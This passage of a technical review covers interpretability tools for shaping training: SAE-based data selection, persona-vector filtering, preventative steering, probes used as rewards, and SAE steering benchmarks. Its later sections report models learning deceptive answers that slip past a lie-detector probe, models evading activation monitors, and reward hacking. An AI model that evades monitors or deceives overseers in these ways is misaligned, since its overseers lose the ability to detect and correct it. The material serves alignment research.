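| CLIP, tested on ImageNet | 3.6 / 4.0 / 6.4 | 7.7 / 10.3 / 12.4 | 12.9 / 15.4 / 16.6 | 20.9 / 24.3 / 25.9 | 26.4 / 29.6 / 30.9 | 32.4 |

The Waterbirds and Spawrious rows show accuracy on the group of images where the classifier does worst. The SAE method beat the best baseline in 16 of the 25 cells. The comparison is demanding because the best baseline differs from cell to cell and nobody could have picked it in advance. The method never came first on Spawrious, although the abstract reports consistent improvements on all benchmarks. Its lead also shrinks as the budget grows.

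The experiments don't show that training on fewer images saves time. Zhang and colleagues used the same number of training steps however many images they used, so a model trained on 10% of the images saw each image more often.

One example suggests why coverage helps. Only 160 of the 23,929 bird photographs activate a feature for a human hand. At a 10% budget, random selection kept 20 of them, while the SAE method kept 60, spread over 50 species. Accuracy on test images with a prominent hand was 28.6% with random selection and 51.4% with the SAE method. A hand does not indicate the species, and a classifier that has seen hands with many species is less likely to use one as a clue.

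On Waterbirds, much of the gain comes from changing the mix of birds and backgrounds. Most of the dataset's training images show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and the SAE method raised the share of exceptions from 4.0% to 18.8%. When the researchers selected images at random but matched the SAE method's mix, accuracy rose from 52.3% to 63.7%, about 70% of the way to the SAE method's 68.6%. Someone who already has background labels could therefore get most of the benefit without an SAE.

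### The features and the selection rule

Zhang and colleagues also ran K-Center on SAE features, and their own rule on the image model's raw activations. Accuracy at a 10% budget was:

| Test | K-Center, raw | K-Center, SAE | Coverage rule, raw | Coverage rule, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds | 31.6 | 32.7 | 34.9 | 42.9 |
| Waterbirds | 57.5 | 61.2 | 68.0 | 68.6 |

On NABirds, the gain comes mainly from combining SAE features with their rule. They conclude that most of the gain comes from the rule, since switching K-Center to SAE features adds 1.1 points and switching to their rule then adds another 10.2. But changing the rule first adds only 3.3 points, and changing the features then adds 8.0. On Waterbirds, nearly all the gain at this budget does come from the rule.

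Combining the selection rule with SAE features makes sense because the rule needs features that are usually off. An SAE feature for hands stays near zero until a hand appears, so its total over the chosen images shows whether any of them contain hands. The entries of a raw activation vary around an average in every image, so it is hard to tell from their totals which concepts are missing.

Rarity alone is a poor basis for choosing training images. On NABirds, ranking images only by how rare their features are gave 33.1% accuracy, below random selection. Dropping the credit from neighbours lowered accuracy from 42.9% to 37.9%.

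The selected images also worked for a vision transformer, a different type of classifier, but the lead on NABirds at the 10% budget fell from 3.2 points to 1.3. On ImageNet, a much broader collection with 1,000 categories, the SAE method beat random selection by at most one point, scoring 49.2% against 48.6% at the 10% budget, 65.2% against 64.2% at 30%, and 67.7% against 67.2% at 50%. A baseline called CCS beat the SAE method at 10% and 50%. A random sample of a broad dataset may already cover most of what a classifier needs.

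### Changing the selection during training

A fixed subset permanently excludes the other examples. Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection*, instead choose a new subset for each pass through the data. An example's score is

α · (common features) + (1 − α) · (rare features) − λ log(1 + u)

The first term counts the dataset's most common SAE features that the example activates, giving less weight to those that occur in many classes. The second term adds up the rarity of all the example's active features. The weight α falls during training, which shifts the emphasis from common features to rare ones. The number u counts how often the example has already been used, and λ sets the penalty for repeated use. For the last 15% of training, the model normally trains on all the data.

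The table gives accuracy for the best baseline and for this method.

| Test and model | 30% of data | 50% | 70% | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-18 | 94.7 / 95.3 | – | 95.9 / 96.1 | 96.1 |
| CIFAR-100 images, ResNet-50 | 75.1 / 75.7 | – | 78.4 / 79.1 | 79.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 66.7 / 73.8 | 71.4 / 73.7 | 73.0 / 73.4 | 73.1 |
| Suicide-risk posts, RoBERTa | 69.1 / 69.5 | 69.7 / 71.5 | 71.6 / 72.5 | 71.0 |

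The CIFAR baselines include other methods that change their selection during training, such as InfoBatch and RS2, and the leads over them are less than one point. The large ImageNet leads are over methods such as K-Center and D², which normally keep one fixed subset. On ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues also trained for more passes at smaller budgets to keep the total computation the same. The last row is the only test on text. It uses a small language model and a fixed selection, with K-Center as the only baseline.

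The ablation on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50 is less favourable to SAEs. The full method reached 79.1% accuracy, while choosing the examples selected least often so far, which requires no SAE, reached 78.1%. Using the SAE scores without the penalty for repeated use reached 76.4%. Rotating through the examples therefore matters more than the SAE features, which add about one point.

### Matching a target

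Covering everything is wasteful if the developer knows what the model is for. In *Matched Data, Better Models*, Das, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) train a type of SAE, measure how often its features occur in a target dataset, and choose training examples whose combined features match that distribution. They tested this on DataComp-medium, a benchmark for filtering image-caption pairs. Among methods that use no outside models, theirs had the highest accuracy on ImageNet and on average over 38 tasks. On the full benchmark, it came within 1% of the best result using less than a fifth of the GPU time.

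Zhang and colleagues included this method among their ten baselines and tested it at budgets of 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 70%. On NABirds it scored 37.5%, 56.3%, 64.5%, 73.7% and 78.2%, which is close to random selection except at the 10% budget. On Waterbirds it scored 61.0%, 64.3%, 70.4%, 75.2% and 74.4%, which is above random selection at 10%, 30% and 50% but below it at 20% and 70%. These tests measure general selection from one dataset, whereas the method is meant to select data that matches a chosen target.

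For language models, *Task-Specific Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Monosemantic Neuronal Activations* (2025) selects training examples whose SAE features resemble those of a few examples of the target task. Single neurons respond to unrelated concepts, so comparing raw neuron activations can make unrelated examples look similar. The paper reports better and more stable results than existing selection methods across several models, tasks and budgets.

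Matching doesn't require an SAE, however. Apple's *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* describes BETR, which matches pretraining data to benchmarks directly. In experiments with more than 500 models, a strong existing dataset needed 2.1 times as much compute to reach the same performance as BETR. Larger models needed less aggressive filtering, so a level of filtering that suits a small model may discard too much data for a large one. For images, *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining* (2025) improves on strong baselines by balancing ordinary concept labels. A fair test of SAE features would compare them with methods like these as well as with random selection.

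### Screening for unwanted traits

Screening training data for a trait requires a direction for that trait, such as the persona vector that Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) describes how to extract it. Researchers have a language model answer questions that invite the trait, once with a prompt to show it and once with a prompt to show its opposite. A second model discards answers that don't fit. The researchers then run both sets of answers through the model under study and average the activations over all the answer tokens in each set. The persona vector v is the difference between the two averages. Researchers have computed it for traits such as "evil", sycophancy and hallucination. To screen data, a developer can average the activations over each training example and take the dot product with v. A high score should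 mean that training on the example will strengthen the trait.

In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tested this assumption with a closely related direction. They asked a model for answers that strongly showed or avoided a behaviour, and fitted a probe to distinguish the two kinds. They then used the probe to score 25,000 examples used to fine-tune OLMo-3 7B, an open model. They removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25%, retrained the model, and compared it with one trained after removing examples at random.

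For most of the seven behaviours, including bold formatting, politically liberal answers and presenting both sides, filtering with the probe worked no better than removing examples at random. The same was true of filtering with a language-model judge or with methods that estimate each example's influence from gradients. About 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words like "feeling", yet removing the top-ranked 10% of examples didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often. Filtering had a clear effect only on refusal of harmful requests.

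The failure may come from assuming that a few examples teach each behaviour. When Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the model only on coding problems, most of the behaviours still appeared. They suspect that earlier training had already taught the model an assistant persona, and that almost any chat data brings it out. Their experiment used a small sample and trained only a small set of added weights, so full-scale training might give different results.

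Screening worked much better when the researchers deliberately added the data that caused the problem. They mixed 6,000 ordinary conversations with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which can train a model to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Each method then removed 6,000 examples.

| Method | Risky examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
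| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Gradient-based influence (EK-FAC) | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation shift caused by fine-tuning | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

The activation-shift method removed slightly fewer risky examples than the gradient-based method but left half as many harmful answers, so it may have picked more influential examples. The judge still did best, which is unsurprising because the financial advice is visibly bad. This test can't show whether a direction would catch examples that look harmless to a reader.

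A more certain advantage of probes is their cost, which Rosser and Lee found was much lower than the judge's. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a similar result for selecting good data rather than removing bad data. Llama-2-7B-Chat did about as well when fine-tuned on examples ranked by probes as on examples ranked by the much larger DeepSeek-V3, and both rankings beat random selection.

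### Steering during training

Filtering also fails when wanted and unwanted behaviour occur in the same examples. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) points out that removing those examples also removes what the model should learn. Preventative steering keeps those examples. During training, the developer adds v to the model's activations to steer it towards the unwanted trait, then removes v once training ends.

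Adding an "evil" direction, v, to a model's activations during training can prevent evil behaviour because it changes what the model has to learn. Grant and colleagues looked at the gradient, which shows how a small change in the activations would affect the model's error on the training text. On "evil" data, training normally pushes activations along v. When v has already been added, training pushes them the other way, and this opposing change remains after v is removed.

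This explanation is incomplete. When Grant and colleagues deleted the part of the gradient along v, preventative steering became weaker but still worked.

On a dataset of moderately evil answers, the method reduced the "evil" score of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.3 to 1.3 out of 100. On a more extreme dataset, the score fell from 91.7 to 33.3. A random vector of the same length had almost no effect. Inoculation prompting instructs the model to show the trait during training and drops the instruction afterwards. Both it and preventative steering reduced the trait in all the settings tested, which covered six traits and four models.

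The protection can also keep the model from learning harmless habits. Grant and colleagues rewrote the evil answers in capital letters, a harmless habit that the model should still learn. Without steering, 99.4% of the model's text was in capitals. At the steering strength used above, this fell to 50.8%. Stronger steering blocked nearly all of the evil behaviour, but it also blocked the capitals.

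*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared methods in nine setups using language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each dataset taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together, such as speaking French and giving harmful advice. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting had the best trade-offs of the existing methods, ahead of one that removes the unwanted directions during training. When a prompt couldn't bring out the unwanted trait, steering worked in two of three setups, while prompting was among the weakest methods.

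Riché and colleagues' own method trains a small set of extra weights to produce the unwanted trait, attaches them during the main training, and then discards them. It did better on average, but the confidence intervals are too wide to say by how much. Results also varied a lot between setups, so success on one trait or model is weak evidence that the method will work on another.

Steering a model during training can change behaviour that has no obvious link to the trait being steered. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that taught hallucination or sycophancy, which raised the trait scores to between 89% and 100%. They then repeated the training with steering and measured how often harmful requests from the HarmBench test succeeded.

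| Trait and model | Trait score, strongest steering | Successful attacks, no steering | Successful attacks, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5 7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5 14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |
| Sycophancy, Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5 7B | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
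| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5 14B | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |

Steering against hallucination changed the models' refusals far more than it changed hallucination. General knowledge and coherence stayed almost constant, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the change in refusals. That change mostly made the models safer, probably because training on the hallucination data had weakened their refusals and steering partly restored them. Steering the 14-billion-parameter model against sycophancy didn't change its result on HarmBench, a safety test, but raised its compliance with unsafe requests on another, XSTest, from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

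## Can a probe supply the reward in training?

A probe can shape training by scoring what the model writes, whereas preventative steering changes the model's activations while it trains. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to the same prompt, each answer gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Checking a biography for invented dates is much harder, because someone has to look up each claim, and a training run needs millions of scores.

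A strong grader is expensive to run, so it labels only a sample of outputs, and a probe learns to predict those labels from the model's activations. The probe then scores everything the model writes during training. The result depends on how closely the probe matches the grader, and on whether it still does after hundreds of updates that push the probe's scores up.

### Probes for invented facts

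Language models hallucinate, stating plausible falsehoods. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to detect these falsehoods as the model writes. They asked models for long, detailed answers and had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and mark each name, date or citation as supported or not. Each token takes the label of its phrase, but in "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong. The training loss therefore gradually shifts from all the tokens in a phrase to the one the probe scores highest.

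On Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.87. Semantic entropy, a more compute-intensive method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71. The probe's AUC rose to 0.90 when the researchers also trained a small set of extra weights, which slightly changes the model.

The labels are imperfect. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In texts with planted errors, the grader found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged phrases. A probe trained on the labels can learn these mistakes too.

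### From detecting errors to rewarding corrections

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) built on this work to train Gemma 3 12B with a method they call reinforcement learning from feature rewards. Its "features" are whatever a probe can detect in the activations. All four probes are dense and use attention, and the method uses no SAE, though its name may suggest one.

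The grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, extracted about five million claims from 77,000 of Gemma's answers and labeled 23% of the claims unsupported. A typical answer contained 65 claims, 15 of them unsupported. Two probes trained on these labels monitor new text. One finds where each claim begins and ends, and the other estimates the probability that the claim is false, with an AUC of 0.94 on held-out claims.

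When this probability reaches 0.7, Gemma has to respond to the flagged claim. It can maintain the claim, retract it by saying it isn't sure, or correct it by giving a specific replacement. Before training, Gemma maintained 39% of the claims the grader had found unsupported, and only 15% of its attempted corrections fixed the error without adding a new one.

Gemini graded about 660,000 of these corrections and retractions, and the researchers used the grades to train and check two reward probes. One estimates the probability p that a correction worked, and the other does the same for retractions. The rewards are:

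correction: p, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95

retraction: 0.65 × (p − λ), with p − λ limited to the same range

The number λ rises when more than 40% of the responses are retractions. A copy of the original Gemma also reads each response. Vague responses get a reward of 0, and illegible ones get −0.2.

These adjustments are necessary because retracting a claim is easier than correcting it. The table shows how the model handled flagged claims during training, averaged over three runs. The last column covers true claims that the monitor flagged by mistake.

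| Training steps | False claims fixed | False claims correctly retracted | True claims maintained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 13% | 37% |
| 60 | 3% | 50% | 5% |
| 360 | 17% | 36% | 0% |

After 60 steps, the model was retracting half of the false claims and fixing almost none. Corrections became more common later, as the penalty on retractions took effect, but the model also stopped defending true claims. The reward rules give credit for corrections and retractions but none for maintaining a claim, so the model learned to give in to every flag. This does limited damage when there is about one mistaken flag per answer, but a less precise monitor would make the damage much worse.

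### Why the probes use a frozen copy

During training, the model being trained, known as the student, writes a response. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the same text, and the reward probes score the copy's activations, never the student's. Training updates only the student.

If the probes read the student's own activations, the student could increase its reward by changing how it represents a false claim while still writing it. When the probes read a frozen copy's activations instead, the student can increase its reward only by changing the text. It may still learn to write text that the probes overrate, so the researchers added the checks for vague and illegible responses.

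After training, Prasad and colleagues used the probes to pick the best of 32 responses to each flagged claim, once with the student's activations and once with the frozen copy's. In both cases, about 55% of the chosen responses resolved the false claim. Users can therefore run the student alone, without keeping the copy in memory.

The experiment shows that 360 steps of training left the student's representations similar enough for the probes to keep working. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own post about the work, concludes that changing behaviour was far easier for the student than changing representations. The experiment doesn't support that comparison, because changing its representations could never have earned the student a reward.

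### Where the 58% comes from

The main result, a 58% fall in hallucinations, is for the trained model with the probes still running. The probes flag claims as the model writes, and the model puts its corrections and retractions in the text. The table breaks the result down, again averaged over three runs.

| Setting | False claims per answer | Reduction, as a share of the original number |
|---|---|---|
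| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model without corrections | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model with corrections in the text | 9.6 | a further 35% |
| The same, after subtracting resolved claims | 7.4 | a further 13% |

The last row also adds back the true claims that the model wrongly withdrew or changed.

The largest part of the fall in false claims comes from placing corrections in context. After a correction, the rest of the answer has fewer false claims, perhaps because the model no longer builds on the first error or because it becomes more cautious. Answers also contained slightly fewer claims (59 instead of 64), which accounts for a small part of the fall.

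Much of this benefit doesn't require training. With the same monitor and its own corrections placed in the text, the original Gemma had about 31% fewer hallucinations. The trained model had about 57% fewer when it also wrote only one response per flagged claim, so training added about 26 percentage points. Without the probes, the trained model gets only the 10% reduction.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same correction and retraction data did less well, reducing hallucinations by 39% with monitoring, though the researchers evaluated only one run. They also asked the original Gemma to rate its own responses from 1 to 10. When the probes chose among 256 responses, the chosen response resolved the claim 34% of the time, compared with 22% when Gemma's ratings decided and 17% for a single response. Prasad and colleagues infer from this that Gemma's activations contain a judgement it can't put into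 words. But the probes had learned from hundreds of thousands of graded examples while Gemma had only a prompt, so part of the gap may come from that training.

In the complete system, the monitor still catches only 56% of false claims, and the model handles 42% of those badly. The corrections also disrupt the text in about 3% of answers. In one such answer about a real court case, the model wrongly said it had never heard of the case, then kept discussing it and retracting its claims.

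Gemini also graded the training data and the final results, so an error it makes consistently would count as an improvement. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand but don't report how often they disagreed with Gemini. On ten standard benchmarks, the trained model scored about the same as the original, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

### What a graded correction costs

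Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini's web search alone costs 3.5 cents per graded response. Their reward system costs about 0.04 cents, roughly one-ninetieth as much. For the 9.8 million responses in the first 300 training steps, the totals are $344,064 for the web search and $3,818 for their system.

These figures leave out the cost of labelling the data for the probes. Grading 660,000 responses at 3.5 cents each would cost about $23,000. With that included, the first training run is about 13 times cheaper than using Gemini throughout, rather than 90 times. The advantage grows again if the developer reuses the probes in later runs.

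### A lie detector for preference labels

A probe can also influence the reward indirectly. In preference learning, a labeller chooses the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict these choices, and its scores serve as the reward. A labeller who can't spot a convincing lie may prefer it to the truth. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) use a linear probe to decide which answers go to a more careful and more expensive labeller.

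Their main dataset has 65,000 scenarios in which a model knows something damaging and a user asks about it. Each scenario comes with a truthful and a deceptive answer. The researchers simulate both labellers by giving the truth a value of 1, a flagged lie −1 and an unflagged lie 2. If T is the value of the truthful answer and L that of the lie, the truth wins with probability

eᵀ / (eᵀ + eᴸ)

An unflagged lie therefore beats the truth 73% of the time, and a flagged one 12%.

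The team trained five Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion. With the threshold set to catch 99% of lies, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. The trend was similar but noisier for Qwen. The result for the largest model comes from a single run.

Larger models were also more honest before training. A language-model judge rated about 80% of the smallest models' answers as deceptive, partly because those models invented details, compared with less than 20% for the largest. The 14% is therefore at most a modest improvement on the largest Llama model's starting rate. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' analysis, the starting model's honesty and the reward model's preferences mattered about equally in most settings.

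Developers may not need the careful labeller, because rejecting every flagged answer worked about as well when the probe caught at least 90% of lies. False alarms are a bigger problem. When trained on prewritten answers, the probe flagged more than half of the truthful answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model at strict settings. On Qwen, a probe trained on a different dataset flagged more than 30% of truthful answers while catching 90% of lies.

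### Lies the model wasn't told to tell

To collect lies from the models themselves, the researchers usually added an instruction to deceive. Some deceptive answers appeared without one, so they could compare instructed lies with spontaneous ones. For each scenario, they measured how often the probe scored the lie above the truthful answer, where 0.5 is guessing. Instructed lies scored between 0.90 and 1.00. The results for spontaneous lies were far lower:

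| Data used to train the probe | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Prewritten answers | 0.54 | 0.53 |

At its normal threshold, the probe flagged 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's.

Hollinsworth and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that the probe is broken, because the spontaneous lies are subtle. Many mislead through omission or euphemism, and some hardly mislead at all. In one scenario, an AI system for a shipping company is asked about the safety of donated goods. The answers labeled "truthful" and "deceptive" both admit, in almost the same words, that explosives passed through undetected. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, assigned these labels. Even the larger GPT-4o, which judged the trained models' answers, agreed with human labels only 86% of the time, so some answers counted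 as missed lies may not be deceptive.

Even so, uninstructed lies matter most in practice, since developers rarely instruct their models to deceive users. The result also fits stress tests of deception probes, in which many probes seemed to detect the instruction to lie rather than the lie. A reward based on such a probe would mainly teach a model not to lie when instructed to.

### The objection to training on a probe

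Optimising against a probe may teach a model to score well on the probe instead of pursuing the goal. In one version of the lie-detector experiments, which used the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's own answers, the threshold was set so that the probe caught about 64% of lies. Under the labelling rule, truthful answers should then win about two-thirds of the comparisons. After training, the model gave deceptive answers to 84% of the test prompts, up from about 30% for the original model. Reinforcement learning favours the highest-scoring answers, which under this rule are the lies that the probe misses.

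A second concern, described in *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, is that if developers penalise "bad thoughts" they detect in a model's activations, the model will learn to have the same thoughts in a form the detector can't recognise. Critics therefore want to reserve interpretability for testing finished models, and some call training on it "the most forbidden technique". According to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, this criticism came up again when Goodfire reproduced its hallucination work on Silico, its platform for training language models.

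Neel Nanda defends research on the technique in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*. He argues that all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to accept training on outputs but forbid training on activations. He also thinks it is not yet clear that interpretability is useful for testing, since he does not trust any existing lie detector.

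A commenter objects that if training on activations makes the bad behaviour disappear, there may be nothing deeper left to examine. After training on outputs, by contrast, a developer can still examine the model's written reasoning and then its activations. Nanda answers that interpretability includes many tools, and that breaking one kind of probe may leave others working. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on how similar the remaining tools are to the one used in training.

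### How probes hold up under training

Models can learn to evade probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite experiments in which models did this when training directly rewarded them for lower scores from monitors of their activations. They also cite work in which including a deception probe in the reward caused similar problems. The researchers prevented these by keeping the model close to its starting point or by changing the weight of the probe's penalty.

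Researchers disagree about whether developers should update the probe during training. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a linear probe with fixed weights stopped working because the model's activations shifted across the probe's boundary during training. Continuously updated probes followed the shift, turning by up to about 90 degrees from their original direction.

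Nanda worries that regularly updating the probe during training will eventually produce a model that no probe can monitor, because the model is trained against each new probe that fits. If the probe stays fixed, he expects that researchers could probably fit a new one after training. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) supports this expectation, since retraining the probes afterwards often restored similar accuracy.

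Probes can also become less accurate when the model isn't trained against them. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The score of a probe fitted to the original model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792. Goodfire's probes didn't show a similar decline, but they detected a different property, and the comparison covers only one short training run.

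### Design choices that reduce the risk

Using a frozen copy removes the reward for changing activations, but the model can still earn reward by writing text that exploits the probe. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) applies Goodfire's method to harmful answers. In Llama, the size of the activations stayed within 3% of the original, though Mistral became harder to monitor in its final layers. With long enough training, the answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored well for harmlessness but were of little use.

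A frozen copy also loses information about how the student arrived at its answer, because it gives the same text the same score whatever the student's reasons were. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) points out that different internal reasoning can produce indistinguishable text, which then earns the same reward. Its remedy is a small reward model that uses signals from the model's attention. Nanda hopes that internals could show whether a model did something for the right reasons, but a frozen copy can't show this about the student. Developers therefore have to choose between protecting the probe from changes in the student and learning something that the student's text doesn't reveal.

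Another safeguard is to limit how far training can move the model. Both Hollinsworth's and Prasad's teams penalise KL divergence, a measure of how much the model's next-token probabilities differ from those of a reference model. But Prasad's team replaces the reference with the current student every 192 steps, so their penalty limits the change in each stage of training rather than the total change.

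A probe can also help training without defining the goal. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), a probe predicts the average reward b that the model will earn on a prompt. A separate verifier still supplies the actual reward r for each answer, and training uses the difference:

advantage = r − b

Training makes an answer more likely when its reward is higher than the predicted reward, b. If b depends only on the prompt, a bad prediction makes training noisier but doesn't change which answer to that prompt earns more reward.

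A probe can instead screen the training examples. *Steering RL Training* tests ways to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task properly. One penalizes answers that a monitor flags, and another leaves them out of training. With a perfect monitor, these interventions prevented hacking, and the model performed at least as well as one trained where hacking was impossible. A probe is not a perfect monitor, and any hack it misses still earns the full reward under either approach.

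A probe also doesn't help much when the output itself can be checked. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* reports that the hacks that emerge in such training are mostly obvious. The model almost never produces the subtle ones that might require a probe to catch, so training has little chance to reinforce them. A probe is more useful for factual claims like Gemma's, which take a web search to check.

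## Do sparse features steer a model better than simpler methods?

Steering competes with prompting and fine-tuning. Steering with an SAE feature also competes with difference-in-means, which needs labelled examples but no dictionary.

### Editing one feature

To edit a feature, Jørgensen and Hansen first encode the activation h into feature strengths, decode those into a reconstruction ĥ, and compute the error e = h − ĥ. They then set the chosen feature's strength to a fixed value α, leave the others unchanged, and decode again. Finally, they add e to the new reconstruction and pass the sum to the rest of the model.

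Suppose an activation has three entries, h = (3, 1, 0.5), and an SAE has two features with directions d₁ = (1, 0, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The encoder gives them strengths of 2 and 1, and we want to raise the second to 5.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction, 2d₁ + 1d₂ | (2.6, 0.8, 0) |
| Reconstruction error | (0.4, 0.2, 0.5) |
| Decoded after the edit, 2d₁ + 5d₂ | (5, 4, 0) |
| The same, with the error added back | (5.4, 4.2, 0.5) |

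Without the error, the model would receive (5, 4, 0). The third entry becomes 0 because neither feature points in that direction. If later layers use that entry, for example to track a character's name, the edit damages something unrelated to the feature. Even setting the second feature to 1, the strength it already has, causes this problem. It should change nothing, but without the error it turns (3, 1, 0.5) into (2.6, 0.8, 0).

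With the error added back, this is the earlier formula for adding only the difference to the original activation. For a single feature f, it reduces to

h′ = h + (α − z_f)d_f

In the example, this is (3, 1, 0.5) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8, 0), which again gives (5.4, 4.2, 0.5). So editing an SAE feature is ordinary steering along its decoder direction, with a step size that depends on how active the feature already is. Some researchers skip the encoder and add the same multiple of d_f at every token. The two methods differ where the feature is already strong. If its strength at a token is already 5, setting it to 5 changes nothing, but adding 4d₂ still moves the activation further along d₂.

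### The AxBench ranking

Much of the debate about steering with SAEs starts from *AXBENCH*, a benchmark that a team mostly at Stanford released in January 2025. The team tested the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B at two layers each. For each layer, it took 500 concepts from published SAE feature labels and prepared 144 training examples per concept for the methods that need them. GPT-4o-mini wrote half of the examples to express the concept, and the other half were ordinary answers from the model being steered.

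Each method then steered the model's answers to ten ordinary instructions per concept, at 14 strengths. Five instructions served to choose the strength for that concept, and the other five provided the score. A language model gave each answer the three ratings from 0 to 2 that Wang and colleagues later adopted, for concept (C), instruction (I) and fluency (F). The score is their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

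Jørgensen and Hansen give an example of how a single rating of 0 makes the overall score 0. They strengthened a "China" feature and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. The model wrote a guide to Beijing, which got 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for the instruction. Its overall score was 0, although an ordinary average would have been 1. Steering that makes the model ignore the instruction therefore scores no better than steering too weak to introduce the concept. With an "alcohol" feature, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. That answer got ratings of 2, 2 and 1, for an overall score of 1.5.

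The table gives averages over the four layers. The detection column comes from a separate test of how well each method recognises texts that contain the concept.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
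| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The prompting method used a language model to write an instruction to include the concept. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights. ReFT-r1, the team's own method, trains a single direction both to detect the concept and to make the model write text that expresses it.

Prompting scored highest by a wide margin, and its lead was greater on the larger model. It scored about 0.7 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while SAE features scored between 0.14 and 0.19. On individual concepts, prompting beat the SAE feature 94.5% of the time, counting ties as half a win. Difference-in-means also outperformed SAE features, but much less consistently, winning 58.7% of the time.

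The detection scores are less informative than they look, because a classifier that only counts words reached 0.914. This suggests that the synthetic texts often contained words that identified the concept. SAE features were also at a disadvantage in both tests, because a wrong label leads the method to select the wrong feature. The Stanford team acknowledges that the published labels are skewed towards individual words and that this partly explains the poor results.

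### Input features and output features

Choosing SAE features with labelled examples raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. Linear probes were among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) offers an explanation by distinguishing input features, which respond to patterns in the text the model has received, from output features, which change what it writes next.

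The 20 tokens that a feature most directly promotes can be found by multiplying its decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into word predictions. For one feature in layer 8, the top tokens are all spellings of "primary", and the feature is also active on that word. Yet strengthening it did not make the model write about anything primary. Weak and medium steering had no clear effect, and strong steering produced "school school school". The feature seems to pass later layers the information that the previous word was "primary", after which "school" is a likely next word.

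One feature in layer 22 makes the model more likely to output spellings of "hair", but it usually isn't active when the word appears in the input. Steering with this feature at the right strength led the model to continue "She saw" with a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. A researcher who looked only at the texts that activate each feature would probably choose the wrong one for steering.

To find output features, Arad and colleagues give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and strengthen one feature by ten times the strength of the most active feature. Among the 20 promoted tokens, they take the one that the model now ranks highest. If its rank is r, its probability is p and the vocabulary has V tokens, they compute

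P = (1 − r/V) · p

The output score is P with the edit minus P without it. A token with a sizeable probability always ranks near the top, so in practice the score is close to the change in probability. The score was 0.808 for the "hair" feature and 0.000005 for the "primary" feature. The test requires one model run per feature and no labelled examples.

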